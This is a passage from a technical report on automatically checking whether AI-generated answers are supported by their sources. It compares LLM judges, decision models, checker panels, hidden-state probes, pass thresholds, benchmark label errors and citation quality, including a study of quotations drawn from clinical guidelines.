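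Small oversights in the setup can distort the results. Do Rosario and Atef, whose company sells claim verification, were comparing two systems when they noticed that only one set of instructions listed wrong names as a reason to reject a claim. They corrected the other set and ran the test again. In an earlier run, many replies were empty because the model's hidden reasoning had used up the token limit. A program that treated empty replies as "unsupported" would have flagged those claims even though the model had given no verdict on them.

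The wording of the instructions also determines how strict the judge is. Seo and colleagues used one set from SAFE, which tells the model to accept a claim that the document strongly implies, and one of their own, which tells it to reject a claim if any of its information is missing from the document. A judge could reasonably accept the Harwood claim about stair-climbing under SAFE's instructions and reject it under the others.

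Worked examples in the prompt can improve the judge's verdicts. Seo and colleagues wrote nine, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", and included the reasoning for each. Nearly every model they tested improved with these examples. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and the small Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 67.2 to 73.9. Four other sets of examples written the same way worked about as well. Seo and colleagues suspect that examples convey borderline cases that a general rule can't easily cover.

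Some of the improvement may have come from the stricter instructions in the prompt with examples, since the prompt without examples used SAFE's instructions. On ambiguously worded claims, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 83% to 57% with the new prompt.

Judges mostly go wrong by reading too loosely. Seo and colleagues classified 68 errors by leading models and found that the judge overlooked a detail of the claim in 47% and misread the evidence in another 37%. Only 7% were numerical. Judges also use outside knowledge. One accepted a claim that the Araona language uses the Spanish letter ñ, inferring this from a phonetic symbol in the document that stands for the same sound. The inference was correct, but the document didn't state it.

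### The four Harwood claims in three checkers

The table illustrates what a word-matcher, an entailment classifier and a judge would probably return for the Harwood answer. The word shares were counted, but the entailment scores and the judge's verdicts are invented.

| Claim | Words found in the passage | Entailment score and label | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial randomised 412 adults | 80% | 0.96, entailed | Supported |
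| Exercise raised unaided stair-climbing from 52% to 61% | 67% | 0.55, entailed or neutral | Depends on the instructions |
| Nobody fell during the trial's exercise sessions | 83% | 0.01, contradicted | Contradicted |
| Supervised exercise after knee replacement is recommended nationally | 67% | 0.03, neutral | Not supported |

The classifier treats "assigned at random" as a paraphrase of "randomised", and "eleven people fell" as incompatible with "nobody fell". If it works sentence by sentence, though, it processes the sentence about falls without the name of the trial and might return "neutral" instead of "contradicted", but the claim fails with either label.

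The numbers and groups in the stair-climbing claim match the passage, but the passage gives no evidence of change over time, so a classifier score near the middle is plausible. A judge can explain the problem if its instructions ask for reasons, which makes it more useful than the classifier to someone who wants to correct the sentence.

A judge is most likely to get the claim about a national recommendation wrong, because it may accept the claim from memory despite the instruction to use only the passage. The word-matcher gives this claim the same score as the stair-climbing claim, although the first is absent from the passage and the second is only badly worded.

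### Decision models

In 2026 several companies released decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Each request contains a question, the claim and the evidence in separate fields, and the permitted answers with their definitions. The model returns a probability for each answer. For the claim about falls, it might return 0.03 for "supported" and 0.97 for "not supported".

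This is called a typed question because the form of the answer is set in advance. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) put the same entailment questions to Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe, and to an ordinary language model. Jev received the text, the question and the options. The ordinary model also needed instructions to reply with one word or one letter. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes other properties a decision model should have, such as giving the same probabilities whatever the order of the options and offering "none of these" as an answer.

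A developer can sometimes get a probability from an ordinary judge by looking at the tokens of its reply. But *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that an ordinary model spreads its probability over all possible text, so its probabilities for "supported" and "not supported" need not add up to 1. Ordinary training also doesn't require these probabilities to match how often the model is right. The developers of Jev and Laya, another decision model, explicitly train for calibration. Laya's reward, like the one Guo and colleagues used, is designed so that the model does best by giving its true chance of being right.

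Decision models are also very cheap. In a test by do Rosario and Atef on 495 human-labelled claims, the decision model Jev cost $0.048 per thousand claims and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93. Their balanced accuracy was about the same, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

Of the claims to which Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported. Its probabilities still separated supported from unsupported claims well, with an AUROC of 0.868. They were less useful for deciding which verdicts to recheck, because they separated Jev's wrong verdicts from its correct ones less well (0.722).

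### Panels of checkers

Since checkers make different mistakes, a developer can combine several. If three checkers each catch 80% of unsupported claims and their errors are independent, a majority vote will catch about 90% (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

Real checkers do worse than this because they tend to get the same claims wrong. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent.

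Hobbs and Hinson's checker uses two decision models and one large general model. The decision models check every claim, and a claim passes if both are confident that it is supported. This step settled 20% of the claims in their test, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. The general model checks the rest. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the three models agree, and a weighted vote settles other disagreements.

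The rule of two keeps more supported claims but catches fewer unsupported ones. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the panel kept 82.5% of supported claims and caught 77.5% of unsupported ones, while the general model alone kept 79.7% and caught 79.5%. Even so, the panel was stricter than either decision model. On claims from Wikipedia, it kept only 71% of the supported ones, against 88% for one of the decision models alone. In many of its mistakes there, it rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial detail missing.

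A panel can also consist entirely of small models. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, which combines ten judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters each, using weights learned from labelled examples. Its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below a leading large model's, at roughly 1/64 of the price.

### The Grounding Probe

All the checkers described so far use a model's final output. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) instead uses a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Earlier methods of this kind needed access to the model that wrote the answer, which rules out most commercial systems. The Grounding Probe uses a separate model, called the observer, so it can check an answer from any system.

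The observer processes the retrieved passages, the question and the answer in one pass, without generating text. The program takes the hidden states of the answer's tokens from a layer near the middle of the observer and averages them into a single list of numbers. A simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) turns this list into a probability that the answer contains unsupported content. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted the classifier on 15,090 RAGTruth answers that people had annotated.

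On 2,700 other RAGTruth answers, the probe reached an AUROC between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on which of four observers it used. Checking each answer took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. When Rathmayr and colleagues instead asked the same observers whether the answers contained anything unsupported, AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728. The hidden states evidently contain information that doesn't appear in the observers' replies. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because the researchers tried only one wording of the question and gave the observers no worked examples.

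MiniCheck scored 0.663 on the same answers. That comparison puts MiniCheck at a disadvantage, because it was built to judge single sentences and here had to judge whole answers. The best result, 0.924, came from averaging the probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a model that marks unsupported words.

The headline figures are also higher because they mix answers from six models with very different error rates. Within a single model's answers, the best version of the probe averaged 0.857. All six models date from 2023, so the probe's performance on current models is unknown. The probe gives one probability for a whole answer, so it might correctly flag the Harwood answer but couldn't show that the error was in the sentence about falls.

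### Tracing a claim back through a longer workflow

Some systems write several intermediate texts before the final answer. They might summarise each of a hundred reports, merge the summaries by topic, and answer from the merged text. Comparing the answer with the original reports can show that a claim is unsupported, but not which step introduced it. VeriTrail, the Microsoft system that uses Claimify to extract claims, works backwards through the steps to find where the claim was introduced.

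VeriTrail starts with the texts the system used to write the final answer. A language model picks out the sentences that bear on the claim, then gives a verdict of "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". To prevent invented evidence, the model returns only sentence numbers, and the program discards any that don't match a sentence. VeriTrail then repeats the procedure on the texts the system used to produce the first set.

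After a favourable or inconclusive verdict, the program follows only the texts that supplied evidence, which keeps the search small. If the verdict is unfavourable, it searches more widely in case it missed something. It stops when it reaches the original sources or after a set number of consecutive unfavourable verdicts.

In one of Microsoft's examples, the claim was that lawmakers in the US had tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies. VeriTrail traced the claim through four steps to a quotation about a North Carolina bill to cap the price of insulin. It judged the claim fully supported, but a reader of the trail can see how narrow the evidence is.

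Another claim was that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The wording one step earlier was only that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales. After two unfavourable verdicts, VeriTrail stopped and traced the error to the writing of the final answer.

If a system summarised the Harwood report correctly but left out the falls when merging the summary with other trials, VeriTrail could find that the merged text supports the claim "Nobody fell" but the summary does not. The merging step would then need fixing.

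VeriTrail makes many calls to a language model. In one of Microsoft's two test collections, the average workflow contained 114,368 separate texts. VeriTrail generally detected unsupported claims better than the methods Microsoft compared it with, but it is a research system and is not for sale.

### Choosing the pass threshold

Any checker that returns a score needs a threshold. Raising it increases the catch rate but lowers the keep rate. In the Harwood table, the stair-climbing claim scored 0.55, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.6. The other three claims get the same result at either threshold.

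The next table shows three thresholds applied to 100 claims, of which 90 are supported and 10 are not. The middle row repeats the worked example from the first section, and the other two rows are invented.

| Threshold | Keep rate | Catch rate | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95.6% | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 80% | 9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 90% | 27 | 1 |

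Balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5, but the best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If passing an unsupported claim does L times as much harm as flagging a supported one, the total harm is 4 + 4L at the lowest threshold, 9 + 2L at the middle one and 27 + L at the highest. The lowest is best if L is under 2.5, the middle one if L is between 2.5 and 18, and the highest if L is over 18. Someone checking drug doses would probably choose the highest threshold, and someone tidying meeting notes would probably choose the lowest.

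Most of the checkers tested with MiniCheck gave scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold had little effect.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) explains that if the scores are well calibrated, the expected accuracy of the answers above a threshold is at least as high as the threshold. This guarantee is of little use if every claim gets the same score, because a threshold then passes all of them or none.

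A developer can also leave uncertain claims undecided. Do Rosario and Atef accepted only Jev's most confident verdicts, which covered 35.2% of all claims. Among the unsupported claims in that group, Jev marked just 2.1% as supported. Another checker or a person would need to check the undecided claims.

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) scores a whole report by roughly the share of its claims that are supported. The system releases the report if it scores 0.80 or above, rewrites it from the same evidence if it scores between 0.65 and 0.80, and gathers more evidence if it scores below 0.65. Contradicted claims count in the calculation. With equal weights, the Harwood answer would score 0.50 if the stair-climbing claim passed. Dropping the contradicted claim about falls before scoring would raise the score to 0.67, and the system would not search for more evidence.

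Setting a threshold well takes more labelled claims than one might expect. Do Rosario and Atef repeatedly used different parts of their 495 claims to choose the best confidence threshold for passing claims from Jev to GPT-6 Astra. The result was usually one of two settings, one that sent 17% of claims to the larger model and another that sent 65%. When the threshold was chosen and tested on the same claims, the combined system's measured accuracy was also 1.72 points higher than on claims not used to choose the threshold.

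A threshold that works on one system's answers may not work on another's. At a threshold of 0.5, the best version of the Grounding Probe had an F1 score of 0.763 over all the RAGTruth answers, about 35% of which contained unsupported content. On answers from the two models that produced unsupported content in only about 10% of their answers, its F1 was about 0.40.

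## How often automatic checkers are right

Developers compare checkers on a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Each item has a source document, a claim, and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The test portion has 29,320 claims from 11 older datasets, and most of the claims are sentences from machine-written summaries and answers. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, expert annotators labelled all the datasets, and checkers are tested without a threshold tuned to each dataset.

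A checker's score is its average balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets, each weighted equally. Without equal weights, RAGTruth would dominate the average, because it has 16,371 of the claims, while the Wikipedia dataset WiCE has only 358.

In mid-November 2026 the highest average on the leaderboard was 79.5%, from the decision model nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, a checker they sell, with a 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. The five best systems on the leaderboard are within one point of each other, so with an interval that wide, the order at the top means very little.

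At the start of 2025, the best score on this benchmark was 77.4%, from a version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 75.9% for GPT-4o and 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter model trained to reason before giving a verdict. General language models have improved greatly since early 2025, but the best score on this benchmark has risen by only about two points. Either the remaining claims are very hard to judge or some of the human labels are wrong, and there is evidence for both.

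### Keep and catch rates on different kinds of text

Hobbs and Hinson report how often their panel of three models, and each of the panel's two decision models working alone, kept supported claims and caught unsupported ones. They don't name the models. One decision model, called the fast checker here, kept 89.1% of supported claims and caught 66.6% of unsupported ones, averaged over the datasets, so it passed about one unsupported claim in three. The other decision model was within a percentage point on both rates. The panel's large general model scored just under 80% on both rates on a smaller sample, so it passed only about one unsupported claim in five, but it also rejected about one supported claim in five.

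These averages hide a wide spread. The table gives percentages for the full test.

| Dataset and type of text | Fast checker kept | Fast checker caught | Panel kept | Panel caught | Panel's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL: steps in a model's reasoning | 95.2 | 80.8 | 96.0 | 85.3 | 90.6 |
| LFQA: long answers to questions | 94.6 | 75.2 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| RAGTruth: text written from supplied passages | 92.7 | 78.9 | 84.9 | 90.8 | 87.8 |
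| WiCE: Wikipedia sentences | 88.3 | 83.4 | 71.2 | 92.7 | 81.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT: chatbot answers | 78.7 | 83.9 | 72.9 | 88.9 | 80.9 |
| TofuEval-MeetB: meeting summaries | 97.3 | 64.7 | 88.1 | 72.7 | 80.4 |
| ClaimVerify: answers from AI search engines | 91.9 | 55.2 | 85.8 | 69.2 | 77.5 |
| AggreFact-CNN: news summaries of several sentences | 97.4 | 36.8 | 95.0 | 57.9 | 76.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum: one-sentence news summaries | 76.5 | 75.1 | 64.9 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
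| TofuEval-MediaS: interview summaries | 97.7 | 47.1 | 91.3 | 58.1 | 74.7 |
| ExpertQA: answers to experts' questions | 70.1 | 51.3 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 60.0 |

The share of unsupported claims caught varies much more than the share of supported claims passed. On summaries of news and interviews, the fast checker passed almost all claims, including more than half of the unsupported ones. On ExpertQA, it did little better than guessing, as did all the leading systems, which scored between 59% and 61%.

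The fast checker caught 21 of the 57 unsupported news summaries (36.8%), partly because the dataset's annotators labelled whole summaries, so the benchmark treats about three sentences as a single claim. Many of the unsupported summaries are mostly right, with one wrong time, name or quantity. The panel caught 33 of the 57. In eight of the 15 cases that only the panel got right, it did so by reading the summary one sentence at a time. AI agents rather than people analysed these errors, but the result fits the advice to split an answer before checking it. A checker given the whole Harwood answer will probably have a catch rate closer to the one for news summaries, while giving it the four claims separately may bring the rate closer to RAGTruth's.

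### Long documents and near-copies

The fast checker's balanced accuracy was 80.2% on documents under 200 words, 78.5% on those of 200 to 399 words, 74.2% on those of 400 to 799 words, and 74.7% on longer ones. The panel's balanced accuracy followed the same pattern but fell less, from 81.0% on the shortest documents to 77.4% on the longest. Length may not be the cause of these drops, since the long documents come from a different mix of datasets than the short ones.

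Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on long documents twice, first whole and then cut into 500-token pieces. It passed claims about 6% less often on average when the documents were cut. Most of the changed verdicts were on claims whose wording matched text in several pieces. On 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10% of these claims went from a pass to a flag, while fewer than 5% changed the other way. A checker that reads in pieces may therefore flag a correct claim that combines facts from distant pages.

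Checkers also rely too much on shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured what share of each claim's two-word sequences also appeared in the document. The five checkers they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers when that share was high, and rejected more of the supported claims when it was low. A checker is likely to miss an error like "412 adults were assigned at random to supervised exercise or usual care after hip replacement", which copies the Harwood passage except for one word. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) also lists misleading word overlap as the most common cause of error on LLM-AggreFact, followed by failure to combine separate pieces of evidence.

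On scientific claims, checkers can make the opposite mistake of being too cautious. In the same analysis, 41.4% of the errors on a set of scientific claims occurred because the checker required the source to state every part of a claim explicitly. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) found that the open model Qwen3 labelled 33.7% of 858 supported scientific claims "not enough evidence", and Llama 3.1 labelled 24.0% that way. A flag on a medical or technical claim may therefore mean only that the source words it differently.

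### Locating the unsupported detail

To correct an answer, a reader needs to know which detail is wrong, and finding that detail is harder than judging a claim as a whole. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four leading models of 2024 could do this on 1,405 summaries of news articles. The researchers described every unsupported detail in each summary, then asked the models to do the same. Another model matched the models' descriptions to the researchers', and its matches agreed well with those made by people.

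The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the unsupported details, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. It found only 26% of the details when it wasn't asked to reason step by step. Asking for a list of errors also identified more of the faulty summaries than asking whether the summary was consistent with its source. Newer models may well do better.

The models most often missed details that were true but absent from the source. One article reported that a Japanese spacecraft had landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly added the asteroid's name, Ryugu, which the article didn't give. To test whether the models' prior knowledge caused these misses, the researchers replaced the true details with similar false ones. The model they tested then detected 88.1% of the false details. A model could miss the Harwood claim about a national recommendation for the same reason.

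Many of the false alarms were facts that the summary had left out, which the models flagged despite instructions to check only what it contained. Others occurred because the models failed to draw a simple inference from the article.

### Different errors behind the same score

Two checkers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can flag quite different claims. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 76.2%, with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which averaged 77.4%. On five of 14 datasets, counting RAGTruth's four parts separately, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On ExpertQA they had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and flagged 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck did nearly the reverse.

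Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can give very different estimates of how often a system makes unsupported claims. On the interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the rate by 12.3 points and the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2 points.

The choice of measure can change which checker scores higher. In Do Rosario and Atef's comparison of Jev and GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Jev had the higher plain accuracy (79.8% against 78.4%) and GPT-6 Astra the higher balanced accuracy (73.8% against 73.3%). Jev passed more of both the supported and the unsupported claims, which helped its plain accuracy because 60% of the claims were supported. Neither figure shows how much more often Jev passed unsupported claims, the error that matters most to a cautious reader.

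### How much of the error is in the labels

A checker loses marks whenever it disagrees with a human label, even if the label is wrong. Seo and colleagues investigated how often this happens. They took 1,749 claims from the 11 datasets and three others, with about equal numbers labelled supported and unsupported. Four language models judged every claim. The researchers then picked out the 344 claims where a model had disagreed with the human label and three automatic judges had accepted its reasoning. Two people reviewed each of these, taking about four minutes per claim.

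| Finding | Claims | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The claim was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised the F1 of all nine models by 8 to 13 points. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and overtook MiniCheck, which rose from 73.4 to 81.2 and fell from second place to fifth.

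These counts put a rough ceiling of 89% on benchmark scores. A perfect checker would match the label on all 1,473 claims that were clear and correctly labelled, none of the 117 mislabelled ones, and perhaps half of the 159 ambiguous ones. If LLM-AggreFact as a whole has similar faults, about half of the gap between 79.5% and 100% is due to the labels.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% to the full datasets, because they had already filtered out many unclear claims and balanced the labels. They also reviewed only claims where at least one model disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with. The reviewers saw the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have swayed them.

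Still, the corrections were concentrated in five of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. The number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 in the sample of news summaries, and from 50 to 29 on ExpertQA, 31 on the interview summaries, 33 on the meeting summaries and 35 on ClaimVerify. None of the other six datasets lost more than nine out of 50. The fast checker also had its lowest catch rates on the five datasets that lost the most. This is partly a result of the method, since datasets where models pass many "unsupported" claims supply more cases for review. But people confirmed the changes, so some of the fast checker's apparent misses were probably correct passes. Its 36.8% catch rate on news summaries is therefore best treated as a lower estimate of what it can do.

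Annotators also miss unsupported claims. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as fully consistent with their articles. A language model suggested possible errors, and people who reviewed the suggestions found unsupported content in 128 of the summaries. A checker that correctly flagged those 128 would have been scored as wrong under the original labels.

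Changing the label would not fix an ambiguous claim. The stair-climbing claim in the Harwood answer has two readings, so one annotator could mark it as supported and another as unsupported, each with good reason. Seo and colleagues call this linguistic ambiguity and found it in 29.6% of their ambiguous claims. In the largest group, 37.7%, the documents gave incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the claim gives a full name.

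Checkers' verdicts on linguistically ambiguous claims differ as much as people's do. Given the same instructions, o1 passed 80.9% of these claims and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 51.1%. The two models gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear claims but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. Whether the stair-climbing claim passes may therefore depend mostly on which model checks it.

### Measuring a checker on one's own claims

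With catch rates between 37% and 84% on different kinds of text, a published average is a poor guide to how a checker will do on, say, a hospital's discharge letters. Godbole and Jia urge users to validate a checker by hand on new material. The procedure is simple, though it takes time:

1. Draw claims at random from answers that the system has actually given, and keep each one with its passage.
2. Have two people label every claim as supported, unsupported or arguable before they see the checker's verdict.
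3. Discuss the disagreements, then set the arguable claims aside and record how many there were.
4. Run the checker with the threshold it will have in daily use, and calculate the keep rate and the catch rate separately.

Both rates are estimates from a sample. If p is the measured rate and n is the number of claims it is based on, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

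For the catch rate, n is the number of unsupported claims. The news summary dataset has 558 claims, but only 57 are unsupported, so the margin on the panel's 57.9% catch rate is 1.96 × √(0.579 × 0.421 / 57), or about 13 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 71%.

The next table shows what this means when a checker catches about 80% of unsupported claims and the system gets one claim in ten wrong. The last column assumes four minutes per claim, the average in the review by Seo and colleagues. Their cases were difficult, so simpler claims should take less time, but a second labeller doubles the total time.

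| Unsupported claims in the sample | Margin on the catch rate | Claims to label | Hours for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 250 | 17 |
| 50 | ±11 points | 500 | 33 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 1,000 | 67 |
| 200 | ±6 points | 2,000 | 133 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 4,000 | 267 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many claims. The keep rate is much easier to measure, because most claims are supported. A sample of 1,000 claims would include 900 supported ones and give a margin of about two points on a keep rate of 90%. Claims from the same answer tend to share errors, so the real margins are somewhat wider unless each claim comes from a different answer.

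Planting errors in supported claims, for example by changing 412 to 421, produces unsupported claims quickly, but it will probably make the checker look better than it is. The models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested were good at detecting false details but bad at detecting true details missing from the source, and nearly all planted errors are false details.

The formula is also unreliable for very small samples. Do Rosario and Atef had only four unsupported claims from RAGTruth, and both of their checkers caught all four. The formula gives a margin of zero, but a checker with a true catch rate of 47% would catch all four about one time in twenty. In an earlier run, Jev missed one of the four, and that one miss lowered its balanced accuracy on the dataset from 92.7% to 79.0%.

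It takes fewer claims to tell which of two checkers catches more unsupported claims if both judge the same ones. Of the 198 unsupported claims in that test, both checkers missed 24, Jev alone missed 22, and GPT-6 Astra alone missed four. The comparison depends only on the 26 claims on which they differed. If the two were equally good at catching unsupported claims, a split as uneven as 22 to four would occur in about one in 2,000 tests. The same 495 claims were too few to show which checker had the higher balanced accuracy, because the difference was about half a point and the margin of error was about five points.

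A labelled sample can also help set the threshold, but the right setting depends on what the threshold is for. Godbole and Jia used labelled claims from one answering system to choose a threshold for MiniCheck, then applied it to five other systems. In one part of RAGTruth, where models answered questions from web passages, the untuned checker misestimated the share of unsupported claims by 14.4 points on average. A threshold chosen to make the number of flags match the number of unsupported claims reduced this error to 3.4 points, but one chosen to maximize balanced accuracy increased it to 20.2.

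Hobbs and Hinson point out that the companies hosting these models can change or withdraw them. The labelled claims are worth keeping because rerunning the checker on them after an update takes minutes.

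## Checking whether citations support what they are attached to

The tests of automatic checkers use claims that someone has already paired with passages. In a cited answer, the system does the pairing and can get it wrong. One of the retrieved pages may support a claim while the link after the sentence opens a different page that doesn't mention the claim.

### Citation recall and citation precision

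Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. When it is low, a reader will find sentences that the links can't confirm. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the sentence they follow, so when precision is low, the reader will open links that don't support the sentence.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) introduced both measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* and had people judge the citations. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used an entailment classifier instead in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. People judge more accurately, but they are slow and expensive, as Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriCite*.

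In the automatic version, a sentence counts towards recall if its cited passages, joined together, entail it. A citation counts towards precision if its sentence passes that test and the citation either supports the sentence alone or is needed for the others to support it. Suppose a sentence compares two groups, citing one page for the exercise group's 61% and another for the usual-care group's 52%. Both citations count because the comparison needs both pages. A third citation, to a page about the trial's funding, would lower precision.

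Each of the four sentences in the Harwood answer cites the passage once. The table gives the scores for the answer as written, then for two altered versions.

| Version of the Harwood answer | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| As written, stair-climbing claim counted as supported | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| As written, stair-climbing claim counted as unsupported | 1/4 = 25% | 1/4 = 25% |
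| Stair-climbing claim supported, no citations on the claims about falls and the national recommendation | 2/4 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Stair-climbing claim supported, irrelevant extra citation on the first sentence | 2/4 = 50% | 2/5 = 40% |

Recall and precision are equal in the first two rows because every sentence has exactly one citation. In the third row, precision is perfect even though the answer still contains the false claim about falls. A developer could improve precision just by having the system cite less, so precision is hard to interpret unless recall is reported too.

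*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) separates three requirements for cited answers: each claim has a citation, the cited evidence supports the claim, and the source is the right one to rely on when sources conflict. Citation recall combines the first two and leaves out the third. An answer that carefully cited the superseded Harwood preprint could score 100% on both measures. A good score also doesn't show that the model took the claim from the page it cites.

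Liu, Zhang and Liang ran an early test on four 2023 search tools, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they followed. Those figures are now out of date, and Eswaran and colleagues describe a later evaluation, CiteEval-Auto, in which retrieval systems cited correctly in most cases. Longer answers still tended to contain more claims that were not fully supported.

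### Copying the supporting words

Even a correct citation can be tedious to check if it links to a two-hundred-page guideline. One remedy is to have the system quote the supporting passage word for word beside the claim. A program then searches the source for the quotation, a simple text comparison that needs no language model and reliably catches invented quotations.

It can't tell whether the quotation is enough. The table shows quotations that a model might attach to the Harwood claims.

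| Claim | Quotation from the passage | Found in the source? | Supports the whole claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Harwood trial randomised 412 adults | "In the Harwood trial, 412 adults were assigned at random" | Yes | Yes |
| Exercise raised unaided stair-climbing from 52% to 61% | "61% of the exercise group" | Yes | No, it omits the 52% and the stairs |
| Nobody fell during the sessions | "during exercise sessions" | Yes | No, it omits the falls |
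| The programme is now recommended nationally | None, because the passage has no such words | – | No |

A reader who sees only "during exercise sessions" beside the claim about falls should notice that the quotation doesn't mention falls. The empty cell is useful too, because a claim with no matching words to copy probably came from somewhere else. The method helps most when the quotation is long enough to include the part of the source sentence that could prove the claim wrong.

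### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models can do this for medical questions in *Verifiable by Construction*. They had a model write 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines, which cover heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third described a patient, and a third asked how to discuss a treatment with a patient.

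For each question, all 14 models received the same guideline sections, so the differences between them come from the writing and not from the search. The instructions asked for two or three short sentences, with a short quotation after each claim. The evaluation then had four stages:

1. A language model picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program recorded whether each claim had a quotation, crediting every quotation to the nearest claim before it.
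3. The program searched the cited section for the quotation, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and similar formatting.
4. A judge, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, decided whether the quotations supported every point of the claim.

The judge received the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the guideline, so it had the same information as a busy clinician who reads the quotations without opening the source.

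All figures in the table are percentages of the model's claims. The last two columns come from follow-up experiments described below.

| Model | With a verified quotation | Fully supported by quotations | After a second search | Fully supported, reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
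| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 | 47.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
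| GLM-4.7 Flash | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

Eleven of the 14 models could copy text accurately and attach it to nearly every claim. The other three, all small models, could not do both. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source, and GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. Under the study's rule, a quotation at the end covers only the last claim, so just 49.6% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims counted as cited. If each quotation can cover up to five claims before it, that figure rises to 86.3%. Anyone comparing citation scores across studies should check which rule each uses.

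Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and attached quotations to 645 of them. All 1,065 quotations passed the search, but they fully supported only 244 of those claims. They partly supported 399 and gave no support to two.

Partial support usually meant that the claim contained a detail missing from the quotation. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended counselling a woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. Of the 401 claims that fell short, 347 had such an added detail. In another 40, the claim made a stronger recommendation than the quotation did, and in nine it extended the recommendation to a wider group of patients. Those errors are more serious because a clinician who acts on them departs from the guideline, but a quotation beside the claim at least makes them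 visible.

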